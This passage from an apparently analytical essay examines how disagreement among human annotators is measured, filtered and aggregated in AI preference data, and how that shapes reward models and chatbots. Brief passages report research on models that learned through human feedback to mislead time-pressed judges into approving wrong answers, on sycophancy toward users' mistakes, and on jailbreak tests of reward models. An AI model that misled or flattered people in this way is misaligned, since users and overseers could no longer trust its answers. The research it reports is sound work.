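For the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues chose seven pairs of similar requests and compared each annotator's ratings within a pair, which gave 673 comparisons. In 240 of these (36%), the two ratings were at least 15 points apart.

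But four of the seven pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating. In one pair, a request for descriptions of children tormenting a cat is much more graphic than the other request. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies", the annotator gave a clearly higher rating to the request that the researchers considered more harmful.

The three pairs of requests that a single researcher judged equivalent provide better evidence. Annotators' two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated two requests for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. The wording may have justified some difference, because one request was about increasing reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms and the other was about maximising power output, which sounds a little more like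 engineering. On average, the whole group rated the first 80 and the second 65.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. It relies on a different measure of inconsistency, which they calculate for each annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

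inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected if she had rated random prompts

They estimate the ratio's denominator by repeatedly drawing the same number of prompts from all those the annotator rated. A ratio near 1 means that she treats prompts on one theme no more alike than prompts in general, which they take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

This measure doesn't suit PluriHarms well, because Li and colleagues deliberately included requests at every level of harm. Suppose five privacy requests range from innocent to dangerous. A careful annotator rates them 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95, while someone who dislikes any question about personal data rates them all 90. The second annotator has an inconsistency of zero, and the careful one may look as if she has no opinion. Someone who clicks at random would also have a ratio near 1, so a filter based on this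 measure would remove careful annotators along with careless ones.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistent ratings are biased towards leniency. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be arithmetic, since someone who rates a whole theme close to 100 has little room to vary. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

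The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew panels only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. Adding the two gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from, but no developer would apply both filters. The paper also doesn't report how many verdicts change when a random half of the annotators is dropped. Some would change, because almost any change of panel can alter the verdict on a prompt that people rate around 50.

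Filtering on this measure therefore changes the labels, though probably less than the paper's summary suggests, and it's unclear whether the new labels are better. The filter probably wouldn't remove many more people from one demographic group than another. Age, politics, education, income and several psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, and women's slightly higher ratio could easily be due to chance. But if the lenient annotators gave their real opinions, the filter would still remove a point of view from the data.

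Cruder filters can affect groups unequally. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They then removed 19 people for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Judging by the published counts, they removed 14 of 61 men (23%) but only 5 of 62 women (8%), and 6 of 29 Black annotators but none of the 22 Latino ones. A gap as large as the one between men and women would arise by chance about one time in 40, and finding one that large is more likely when several comparisons are made. The men may also have been more careless. Someone who gives 350 conversations the same label probably isn't reading them, but speed is weaker evidence of carelessness, because some people read or decide quickly.

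### Differences between groups and countries

Aroyo and colleagues designed DICES to compare groups of raters. They recruited roughly balanced numbers by ethnicity and age and had everyone judge every conversation, so differences between groups can't come from differences in the material. In the conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe.

The group with the most internal agreement depends on the measure. White annotators were the most likely to choose their own group's most popular answer, while Latino annotators had the highest score on a standard reliability measure. Multiracial annotators agreed least by the first measure, but only 13 of them remained after the filter.

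Annotators and experts disagreed more in the published comparison. Trust and safety specialists, who also write the guidelines for this kind of work, labelled the same conversations as the annotators and disagreed with the annotators' majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations the specialists said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse. The annotators were more lenient even though a single yes to any of 16 questions made a conversation unsafe. If a project had used the specialists' labels as gold questions, an annotator who always gave the majority's answer would have failed about a third of them. The disagreement rate might be lower for ordinary chats, since the researchers chose many of these conversations because somebody had already labelled them unsafe.

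In PluriHarms, people who had experienced more abuse online tended to rate requests as more harmful, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to rate them as less harmful. All the measured traits together accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. Features of the requests accounted for 27%. Li and colleagues point out that traits could never have explained much, because most of the variation is between requests. Their tests probably overstate how certain the trait effects are, because the model doesn't account for some people being generally stricter than others. It therefore treats 150 ratings from one graduate almost like evidence from 150 graduates.

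An annotator's sex, politics and education are therefore a poor substitute for that person's own judgments. Two liberal women with the same degree can easily disagree about a request, and a dataset that recorded only group averages would lose that disagreement.

There is less evidence on differences between countries. Aroyo and colleagues also collected 60 to 70 judgments on each of 990 conversations from annotators in India and the United States, but their paper analyses only the American dataset. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country. Even if 20 people are a random sample of their country and half of them prefer a response, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. Participants also scored responses in their own conversations, so scores may differ between countries because people asked about different things.

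Estimates become less certain when annotators are divided into smaller groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety (2023)* estimates how safety judgments vary across combinations of traits. For one of the smallest groups, the estimate is close to zero, but the plausible range runs from about −3.2 to 3.3, which includes large differences in either direction.

A real difference between countries could also have causes other than culture. If a company hires through one vendor in India and another in the United States, annotators' training, pay and reviewers will differ along with their nationality.

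### When several responses are acceptable

Some recorded disagreement exists only because annotators had to choose one response. If two annotators think both responses are fine, but one picks A and the other picks B, a preference dataset records a disagreement.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "preference-validity compression" for cases where several responses may be acceptable but the developer keeps only the most popular as the training target, which makes the others look no different from bad ones. Its example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, but the federation called Malaysia, which added Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, dates from 1963, so someone from Sabah might reasonably prefer the later date.

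Chua and colleagues took recurring topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts and had a language model turn them into prompts. Three models answered each prompt. The annotators were twenty Malaysians from different ethnic groups, regions and age bands. Three of them judged whether each response to a prompt was acceptable and gave a short written reason. They could accept all three responses or none. After removing incoherent prompts and those without a full set of judgments, the researchers had 107 prompts and 963 ratings.

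On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three people. Chua and colleagues call the extra responses "hidden consensus", because a developer who kept only the winning response would discard them.

This result alone can't show that the responses appealed to different cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, at least two of three people would have accepted any given response 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses, which is close to the observed 79%. The written reasons suggest that many participants didn't answer at random, but three competent models may just have given three decent answers. A set of prompts with no local or cultural content would have made a useful comparison.

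The study also reports that choosing a single winner makes one response look dominant. The response in position A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although B had the most acceptances overall (220, against 212 for A and 193 for C). Ties are common with only three judges per prompt, and a rule that gives ties to the earlier letter would produce this pattern. The paper describes its handling of ties as arbitrary.

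The format is still useful because it separates people who reject a response from people who only prefer another, and asking whether each response is acceptable takes little longer than asking which is better.

### Annotators under stress

An annotator's judgment may also depend on the state she is in. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse and suicide all week, may come to prefer responses that comfort users at once, affirm their feelings without reservation and leave practical advice for later.

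They use a simple formula to show why collecting more labels wouldn't remove such a shift:

share choosing the comforting response = p + f × d

Suppose 50% of annotators would choose a given response in an ordinary state, 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose it. The share choosing it becomes 53%, however many labels the developer buys. Annotators who share an office and a schedule may also shift together. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and their answers are modestly correlated within each group (0.1 on a scale where 1 is identical), they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Checks on agreement wouldn't reveal the problem, since their choices would all shift in the same direction.

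These numbers are all illustrations. The paper contains a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data on annotators. Its evidence that the work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people look at violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses. The prediction most directly about annotators is that their preference for comforting responses grows with their exposure to distressing content, and only companies with records of individual annotators can test it.

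The planned pilot wouldn't test the hypothesis either, as its designers say. They would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from successive stages of training, and measure how early and how strongly each validates the user's feelings. This would show whether their measures work. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the comparisons newly generated for Tulu 3, so even a clear result would provide little evidence about tired or distressed people.

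A developer could test this more directly during ordinary work by randomly assigning annotators to a block of distressing prompts or an equally long block of dull ones. Before and after the block, all annotators would make the same comparisons between a comforting and a practical response. If both groups' choices changed equally, fatigue or practice would be the likelier cause. If only the group that read distressing prompts changed, the hypothesis would have its first real support.

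### What the published records leave out

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally came with only one combined label per pair. Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement in them because the datasets' creators helped to release the individual labels. But without annotator IDs, individual labels don't show whether the same person dissents every time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets don't reliably include these IDs and usually lack any record of workload, breaks or what an annotator had read earlier in the day.

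Without the guidelines, an analyst can't tell whether annotators disagreed because one of them made a mistake or because their opinions differed. When annotators in HelpSteer2 disagreed over length, choosing the longer answer was an error if the instructions asked for concise answers, but a matter of taste if they didn't mention length.

When a dataset doesn't report its pay rules, small minorities of labels are hard to interpret. If 10% of labels favour blunt responses over warm ones, perhaps 10% of annotators like bluntness, or perhaps 30% do and two-thirds of them stopped choosing blunt responses after a reviewer rejected their work. An annotator who has learned to pick the warm response would pass Ghafouri and colleagues' checks and appear to genuinely prefer warmth.

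Datasets can also omit annotators whose work a company rejected. Readers can see the uneven removal of men from DICES only because Aroyo and colleagues published the annotator group's make-up before and after filtering. If a company deletes rejected annotators' labels before releasing a dataset, an analyst can't check whether the filter removed people for careless work or for unpopular views.

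## What models learn from labels with more or less disagreement

Even when a developer keeps every annotator's label, the trained chatbot can still give the majority's preferred response almost every time. How often it gives the minority's preferred response depends partly on the labels and partly on how hard the developer trains it to earn high scores.

### From votes to responses

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and the developer keeps all the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that fits them best is

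rA − rB = log(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85

Suppose a guideline favours A, or annotators lose pay for choosing B, and the recorded split becomes 95 to 5. The gap rises to log(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.94, even though nobody's opinion of the two responses has changed.

In the next step, the developer adjusts the chatbot to maximise

average reward − b × (distance from the starting model)

The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and b is the strength of the penalty. The chatbot that does best on this formula multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/b), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling cancels out when comparing two responses, which leaves

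final odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((rA − rB) / b)

If the starting model was equally likely to write either response, the final odds are as follows.

| Recorded split | Reward gap | Final odds, b = 1 | Final odds, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 0.85 | 2.3 to 1 | about 4,800 to 1 |
| 95 to 5 | 2.94 | 19 to 1 | about 6 trillion to 1 |

With b = 1, the chatbot reproduces the vote and writes B 30% of the time. With b = 0.1, a common setting in direct preference optimisation, the chatbot's odds are the vote's odds raised to the tenth power. B then practically disappears under either set of labels, because no user would notice the difference between odds of 4,800 to 1 and 6 trillion to 1, so keeping disagreement in the data does not by itself keep it in the model. Real training stops short of this optimum, so chatbots approach the odds in the table without reaching them.

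The inflated gap matters more when responses differ in several ways at once. Suppose A is warm and B is plain, and 80% of annotators prefer an accurate response to an inaccurate one. Accuracy then adds log 4, or about 1.39, to a response's score. If the effects of accuracy and warmth are additive, an accurate plain response beats an inaccurate warm one by 0.54 when warmth adds 0.85. When warmth adds 2.94, the inaccurate warm response wins by 1.56. Pressure to agree about tone can therefore make a chatbot less accurate, even if every label about accuracy stays the same.

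A majority vote hides more disagreement than the 95 to 5 split, because it records 70 to 30 as 100 to 0. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that training on majority votes made classifiers overconfident about posts that annotators were divided over, on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. The paper tested one small language model on one dataset, and only hypothesizes that the same effect occurs in reward models. It also acknowledges that when annotators split two to one, the one who disagreed may have misread the post.

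A 2025 study by Lily Zhang and others, cited in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), found much less variation in preferences among 21 leading language models than among 15,000 people in five countries. Preference labels may have caused this gap, but it could also come from the text the models first learned from.

### Pooling annotators with different tastes

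When there are more than two responses, pooled labels can favour one that most annotators rank second. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count when something that affects annotators' choices isn't an input to the model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions she followed. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each response by its average share of wins against the others.

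Suppose annotators rank a warm, a plain and a blunt reply to a user who has failed an exam, from best to worst. Sixty percent like warmth and rank the replies warm, plain, blunt. The other 40% find sympathy from a chatbot grating and rank them plain, blunt, warm.

| Reply | Preferred to warm | Preferred to plain | Preferred to blunt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
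| Plain | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blunt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The plain reply gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer the warm one. This may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks the plain reply last. But the result depends on including the blunt reply, which nobody ranks first. Without it, the warm reply wins by 60 to 40. Developers therefore influence whose preferences prevail when they choose which responses annotators compare.

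Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer blunt to plain, the plain reply's average falls to 40% and the warm reply wins. Anyone who cares what the model learns has this incentive to misreport, regardless of pay, though one annotator among hundreds has little influence. Users who coordinate their clicks on a public chatbot's feedback buttons might have more.

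Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information benefits a poor student by 10 points and annoys a rich one by 1 point. If 80% of users are rich, including it is worth 1.2 points on average, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that simply giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

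The Borda result is harmless if disagreement is mostly noise. When the hidden influences scatter annotators' opinions of every response in the same way, the reward model still ranks responses by their average value. The result becomes a problem when some annotators consistently want something different from the others. The proof also assumes unlimited labels and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, whereas a real reward model has to generalise from a few responses per prompt.

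Guidelines can also be a hidden influence, as in Anthropic's public dataset, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at predicting which ordinary responses annotators found more helpful. The model trained on both sets of labels, with no record of which standard produced each one, scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of the jailbreaks.

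### Changing the annotators, the scale and the votes

Ali and colleagues directly tested how the treatment of disagreement affects a trained chatbot. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, many of them hostile. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters, who differed 85% of the time.

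The researchers then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of these ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' new responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in this score compared with the same models without this training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
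| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that inclusive methods make models safer.

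The table doesn't quite support that explanation. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it hides disagreement. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3. Majority voting did barely better than using one person's rating. Ties must have been common with about three raters and five possible answers, and the researchers broke them at random, so many "majority" labels were one person's opinion. The average may have worked better because it used everyone's rating, whether or not they agreed.

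The training sets also differed in size. The full set had 5,475 toxicity ratings, while majority voting left one label for each of the 1,761 responses. If raters disagreed on 85% of responses, the unanimous set had only about 260. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of consensus itself. A fairer test would compare it with a model trained on 260 contested responses.

The scale results call for some of the same caution because Ali and colleagues created the shorter scales by merging answers on the five-point one, and the two-point version dropped neutral ratings. People who see only "agree" and "disagree" might not answer as this conversion assumes. Still, the result fits the Pell Grant example, in that a scale records some information about strength of feeling that a forced choice loses.

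Changing who supplied the ratings had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. The two groups in each comparison contributed equal numbers of ratings. The training algorithm had a larger effect than any of these changes. In training for both qualities at once, direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by 0.020.

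The group results do not show that some groups give better feedback. Conservative and Black participants were more likely to call the original responses emotionally aware, and GPT-4o-mini gave lower scores to the models trained on their ratings. Those scores depend on GPT-4o-mini's own standard for emotional awareness. Two human experts agreed with the scores about 85% of the time, but on only 50 responses, and nobody asked Black or conservative participants what they thought of the models trained on their own groups' feedback.

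The experiment also couldn't show whether the models had kept a range of views. The researchers had each model give its most likely response every time, so a model that favoured an answer 70% of the time would have looked the same as one that favoured it 99% of the time. The study does show that how disagreement is handled can change a chatbot's behaviour more than the choice between male and female raters does.

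### The case for cleaner labels

Other developers have improved reward models by instead correcting labels that look wrong. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, one of the largest such projects, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million after checking them.

In the first stage, a language model wrote a short guideline for each pair and noted how objective and how controversial the choice was. Human annotators then verified labels under a strict protocol that required them to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run to see whether it worked. Other language models, prompted with similar human-checked examples, labelled further pairs, and the project repeatedly sought out pairs like those its current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, software alone checked the remaining millions.

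One resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model listed, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. On the benchmark made from real people's preferences, the new model scored 70.6 against 64.2, so the gain extended beyond mathematics and code, where one answer is plainly right. The project changed the amount of data and the underlying models as well as the labels, but the researchers report that, in further tests, both the checking and the scale contributed to the gain.

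Two smaller studies reversed suspicious labels instead of checking them by hand. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference made a reward model worse, and that flipping their labels made it better. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model's predictions conflicted with 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and 20% of those in a summarisation dataset. Chatbots trained on the flipped labels won more comparisons with the starting model than chatbots trained on the original labels did.

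Many of the flipped labels were probably mistakes, given how often Anthropic's researchers and annotators had disagreed. But suppose 75% of annotators sincerely prefer detailed answers and 25% prefer short ones. A model that has learned the majority's preference will predict the opposite of the minority's labels, and flipping those labels makes the data unanimous. The chatbot may then win more comparisons, because most judges also prefer detail. *RLTHF* used the flipped labels as the correct answers in all its experiments, so a model would not be marked wrong for contradicting any minority view that the flipping had removed.

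### What benchmarks miss

Benchmarks for reward models usually count how often the model gives the higher score to the response labeled better. A model that has learned to score response A 0.85 above response B therefore gets the same mark as one that has learned to score it 2.94 above.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, show how much such a test can miss. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 30% of the training pairs in four public datasets. The reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the dataset and model size, but their confidence fell a great deal, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50%.

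Simple arithmetic explains both results. If a share p of annotators prefers A and the researchers flip a fraction f of labels, the recorded share becomes

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

If 90% of labels favor response A and 30% of all labels are then flipped at random, A's share falls to 66%. The reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.66, but accuracy may not change because A still has the majority. More uniform labels widen the gap, also without necessarily changing accuracy.

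A better test for lost pluralism would use individual annotators' labels and penalise misplaced confidence. On a pair that divides people 70 to 30, a reward model that predicts 70% has an average loss of 0.61, using the formula developers use in training. One that predicts 95% has a loss of 0.93, although both models have the same 70% accuracy on the individual labels. The Skywork project has recorded how controversial its pairs are, so it could begin by comparing reward models' confidence on controversial and uncontroversial pairs. It would need several people's labels for each pair to know whether that confidence was justified.

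Random flips also imitate human disagreement poorly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows what it calls a standard protocol, using random swaps to represent labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random swaps favor no particular kind of answer, whereas an annotator who prefers short answers disagrees in favor of shorter ones every time. A method that learns to disregard random swaps may disregard her labels as well.

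Systematic errors do more damage than Shen and colleagues' results might suggest. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance that a label was flipped depended on features of the pair, such as length. As flips became more common, the accuracy of direct preference optimisation and the quality of its responses fell sharply. The two studies differ in both training method and type of error, so they don't isolate the cause, but errors linked to length do teach the model a false association between length and preference.

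### Errors that annotators approve

The clearest examples of shared errors involve confident wording. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models produce more and less assertive answers, then asked annotators to mark the errors. Assertive wording changed how many factual errors annotators marked. Overall preference scores also underweighted factual accuracy, and preliminary evidence suggested that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

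*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's stated views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written response that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After training on human feedback, the model was no better at answering the questions, but it was better at persuading people, and they approved more wrong answers. The time limit makes the result especially relevant to annotators who have to hurry, though the study doesn't show how much a longer limit would have helped.

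Under these conditions, a minority of dissenting labels may be the only sign of an error. If 30% of annotators notice a false claim in a fluent response and mark it down, weighting all labels equally still leaves the false response 0.85 points ahead. If a penalty for disagreement stops most of them from marking it down, the lead grows to 2.94. To train the model towards the truth, the developer also has to find out why those annotators dissented and give their labels more weight, or have someone check the claim. Skywork's annotators had to look up factual claims, which addresses this problem without requiring them to agree on matters of taste.

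The common preference for long answers can hide errors in the same way, if annotators take detail for accuracy.

### Training for several views

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to train on the share of people who chose each response instead of on the winner. For a single pair, this gives the same average loss as training on every label, so a 70% target for A is equivalent to seven votes for A and three for B. The developer needs several labels per pair but no new algorithm. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* also found that softened labels improved a reward model, though the aim there was to limit the effect of wrong labels.

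For the chatbot's responses to show the same split, the developer would also have to set b close to 1. But this would preserve annotators' mistakes as faithfully as their opinions. If 10% of annotators chose a response with the wrong drug dose, the chatbot would give that dose 10% of the time. A developer would want a strong penalty where people differ in taste and a weak one where some of them are wrong, and would need to know how much of each disagreement comes from taste and how much from error.

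Siththaranjan and colleagues instead have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. One version predicts an average score and a spread, and another assigns probabilities to several possible scores. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the response or were given different instructions for judging it. On Anthropic's data, the first version attributed 11% of the variation in scores to hidden influences when trained on helpfulness labels alone, 23% on harmlessness labels alone and 47% on the two combined. It detected the conflict between the two sets of instructions even though the data didn't identify which instructions produced each label.

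They then ranked responses by the bottom 1% of the predicted range, which favours responses that nobody is likely to hate. With the second version, the reward model ranked the harmful answer higher for 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, down from 25.1% for the ordinary reward model. The researchers say this didn't hurt performance on harmless prompts, though accuracy there was 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's. They tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them. Ranking by the worst case protects a minority from responses it detests, but it could also let a very small minority veto responses that everyone else values, so it isn't the same as pluralism.

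Training a separate reward model for each group lets groups keep different standards, but each model learns from fewer labels, and the chatbot has to know or guess which group a user belongs to. People within a group may not agree much either. In Ali and colleagues' study, chance-corrected agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44. A model trained on conservatives' ratings still pools ratings from people who often disagree, so the Borda problem also arises within the group.

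A max-min objective trains a single chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. In the earlier example of the user who failed an exam, the 60% who like warmth might score the warm reply 10 and the plain one 6, while the other 40% might score them 3 and 8. The warm reply has the higher average, 7.2 against 6.8, but max-min picks the plain reply because its lowest score is 6, compared with 3 for the warm reply. Chakraborty and colleagues, who proposed this approach as MaxMin-RLHF in 2024, report that it improved win rates for minority groups by more than 33% without making the majority worse off.

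Max-min requires someone to define the groups, and the result can depend heavily on how they are defined. Scores must also mean the same thing in every group. A group that uses the bottom of the scale freely gets more influence, which gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. Users also still get a single kind of response.

A chatbot can sometimes include several views in one answer. For example, if a user asks when Malaysia became independent, it can give both 1957 and 1963 and explain the difference. Chua and colleagues warn that even a diverse group of annotators can produce a reward model with a single standard. But people who would otherwise be divided might vote for an answer that gives both dates. Combining views works less well for tone, since a reply can't be both warm and blunt. The chatbot would have to vary its tone between replies or let users choose.

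## Whose judgment the labels should carry

Keeping several views in a model is worthwhile only if the developer wanted annotators' own views. Coyne argues that developers rarely explain what annotators' judgments are for, and he distinguishes three possible roles. Annotators may extend the system designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may hold authority, which means their decision should be followed because of whom they represent, even if the developer thinks it is wrong.

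### Extension, evidence and authority

Annotators who extend the designers' judgment should answer as the designers would. When two of these annotators disagree, at least one has misjudged what the designers would say, unless the designers themselves haven't decided. The developer should recruit people who reproduce its judgments well, give them detailed guidelines, test them on gold questions with the designers' answers, and drop those who diverge too often. A bonus for matching the designers also suits this role. Coyne adds that calls for more diverse annotators are misplaced for this role, since people who resemble the designers will probably predict their answers best.

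Annotators who supply evidence about facts need relevant knowledge, and if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Coyne thinks a majority vote is defensible here because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each annotator has a 70% chance of being right, and they err independently, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, perhaps because the error is easy to miss, the majority is right 32% of the time. Paying annotators to agree also undermines the theorem's assumption of independence, because they start guessing each other's answers. A bonus for matching a verified answer avoids that problem.

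Collecting evidence about a community's opinions is more like running a poll. Disagreement is part of the finding, so Coyne advises against using agreement scores or gold questions, and against reducing the result to a single winner. The developer can recruit a representative sample and ask people for their own views, which calls for flat pay. It can also ask people to predict what the community thinks, and then a bonus for accuracy makes sense if the developer scores the predictions against a real survey and not against other annotators' guesses.

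Authority depends on who the annotators are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", chosen at random or to be representative, whose decisions the developer has agreed to follow. Disagreement is normal, as in a parliament, and a voting rule settles it. He starts with majority rule but notes that losers have more reason to accept a result when they can expect to win other votes. A religious minority that loses every vote on end-of-life questions has less reason to accept the results.

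Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over the designers they work for, just as governments create independent agencies and then accept their decisions. The comparison holds only if annotators have similar job protection. Officials at an independent agency can't normally lose their jobs over one unwelcome ruling, but a developer can drop an annotator without notice. Annotators therefore need flat pay and a guaranteed term to have this authority.

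The non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe are a particular problem for this role. Legislators hear arguments before they vote, so a developer that wants binding decisions from the public would have to pay people to read and discuss the issue first.

### One request about assisted dying

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Is assisted dying legal in Jersey, and should it be?", and the developer's policy requires the chatbot to explain both sides of contested moral questions without taking a side. According to Mondaq's *Jersey Assisted Dying Legislation*, the island's law received Royal Assent in 2026, but the service can't start before September 2027.

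Response A gives the correct date and sets out both sides well, but concludes that the law is right. Response B wrongly claims that islanders can already use the service. It takes no side, but it describes supporters' concern for dignity at length and attributes all opposition to religion.

A is better on the facts, and anyone can check this, though doing so takes some knowledge. New York's law, as described in CBS News' *Medical Aid in Dying law takes effect in N.Y*, requires patients to take the medication themselves, while Jersey's also lets a willing health professional administer it. An annotator who knew only New York's law could mistake an accurate answer about Jersey for an error.

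On the policy, B is better, because A takes a side. The public's opinion of the policy doesn't matter for this question.

Fairness is harder to judge. Opponents also make non-religious arguments. In Christian Today's *Disappointment as Jersey becomes first part of British Isles*, the campaign group Care Not Killing objects that the safeguard against coercion amounts to a doctor asking patients whether anyone has coerced them. An opponent might prefer A for presenting this argument properly, or B for not telling users that opponents are wrong. Coyne recommends the authority role for political controversies, since reasonable people disagree and the developer has no special standing to decide for them.

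| | Are the facts right? | Does it follow the policy? | Is it fair to both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's role | Evidence | Extension | Authority |
| Disagreement means | Somebody is wrong | Somebody misread the policy, or it has a gap | People hold different views |
| Recruit | People who can research the law | People trained on the policy | A representative sample |
| Guidelines | Sources to consult | Detailed rules and examples | A short, neutral question |
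| Checks | Verified answers | The designers' answers | Checks for attention only |
| Pay | Bonus for accuracy | Bonus for matching the designers | Flat, whatever the answer |

If the developer asks only which response is better and 60% of annotators choose A, the other 40% may have overlooked the wrong date in B, put the policy first, or found A's conclusion unfair. The developer can't tell whether to hire better researchers, clarify the policy, or respect a difference of opinion.

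A single pay rule fails too. If the rule penalises disagreement with the majority, an annotator who looks up the date can lose money when most of her colleagues didn't, and one who reports an unpopular view of fairness loses money. Penalising departures from the designers' answers works for questions about the policy, and for factual questions if the designers have the facts right, but it makes the designers the judges of their own fairness. With no penalty or bonus, annotators can report their views on fairness honestly, but they earn nothing extra for looking up the date.

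Real labels also suggest that an overall preference is a poor substitute for separate judgments. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) analysed a public safety dataset from Peking University in which people had labelled responses for general preference, helpfulness and safety. For each kind of label, it ranked 21 principles, such as "be helpful", by how often the labels agreed with them when principles conflicted. The general preference ranking ordered 26% of pairs of principles differently from the helpfulness ranking, and 32% differently from the safety ranking. These percentages are rough, because sampling error alone would reorder some pairs and because GPT-4o decided which response fitted each principle better.

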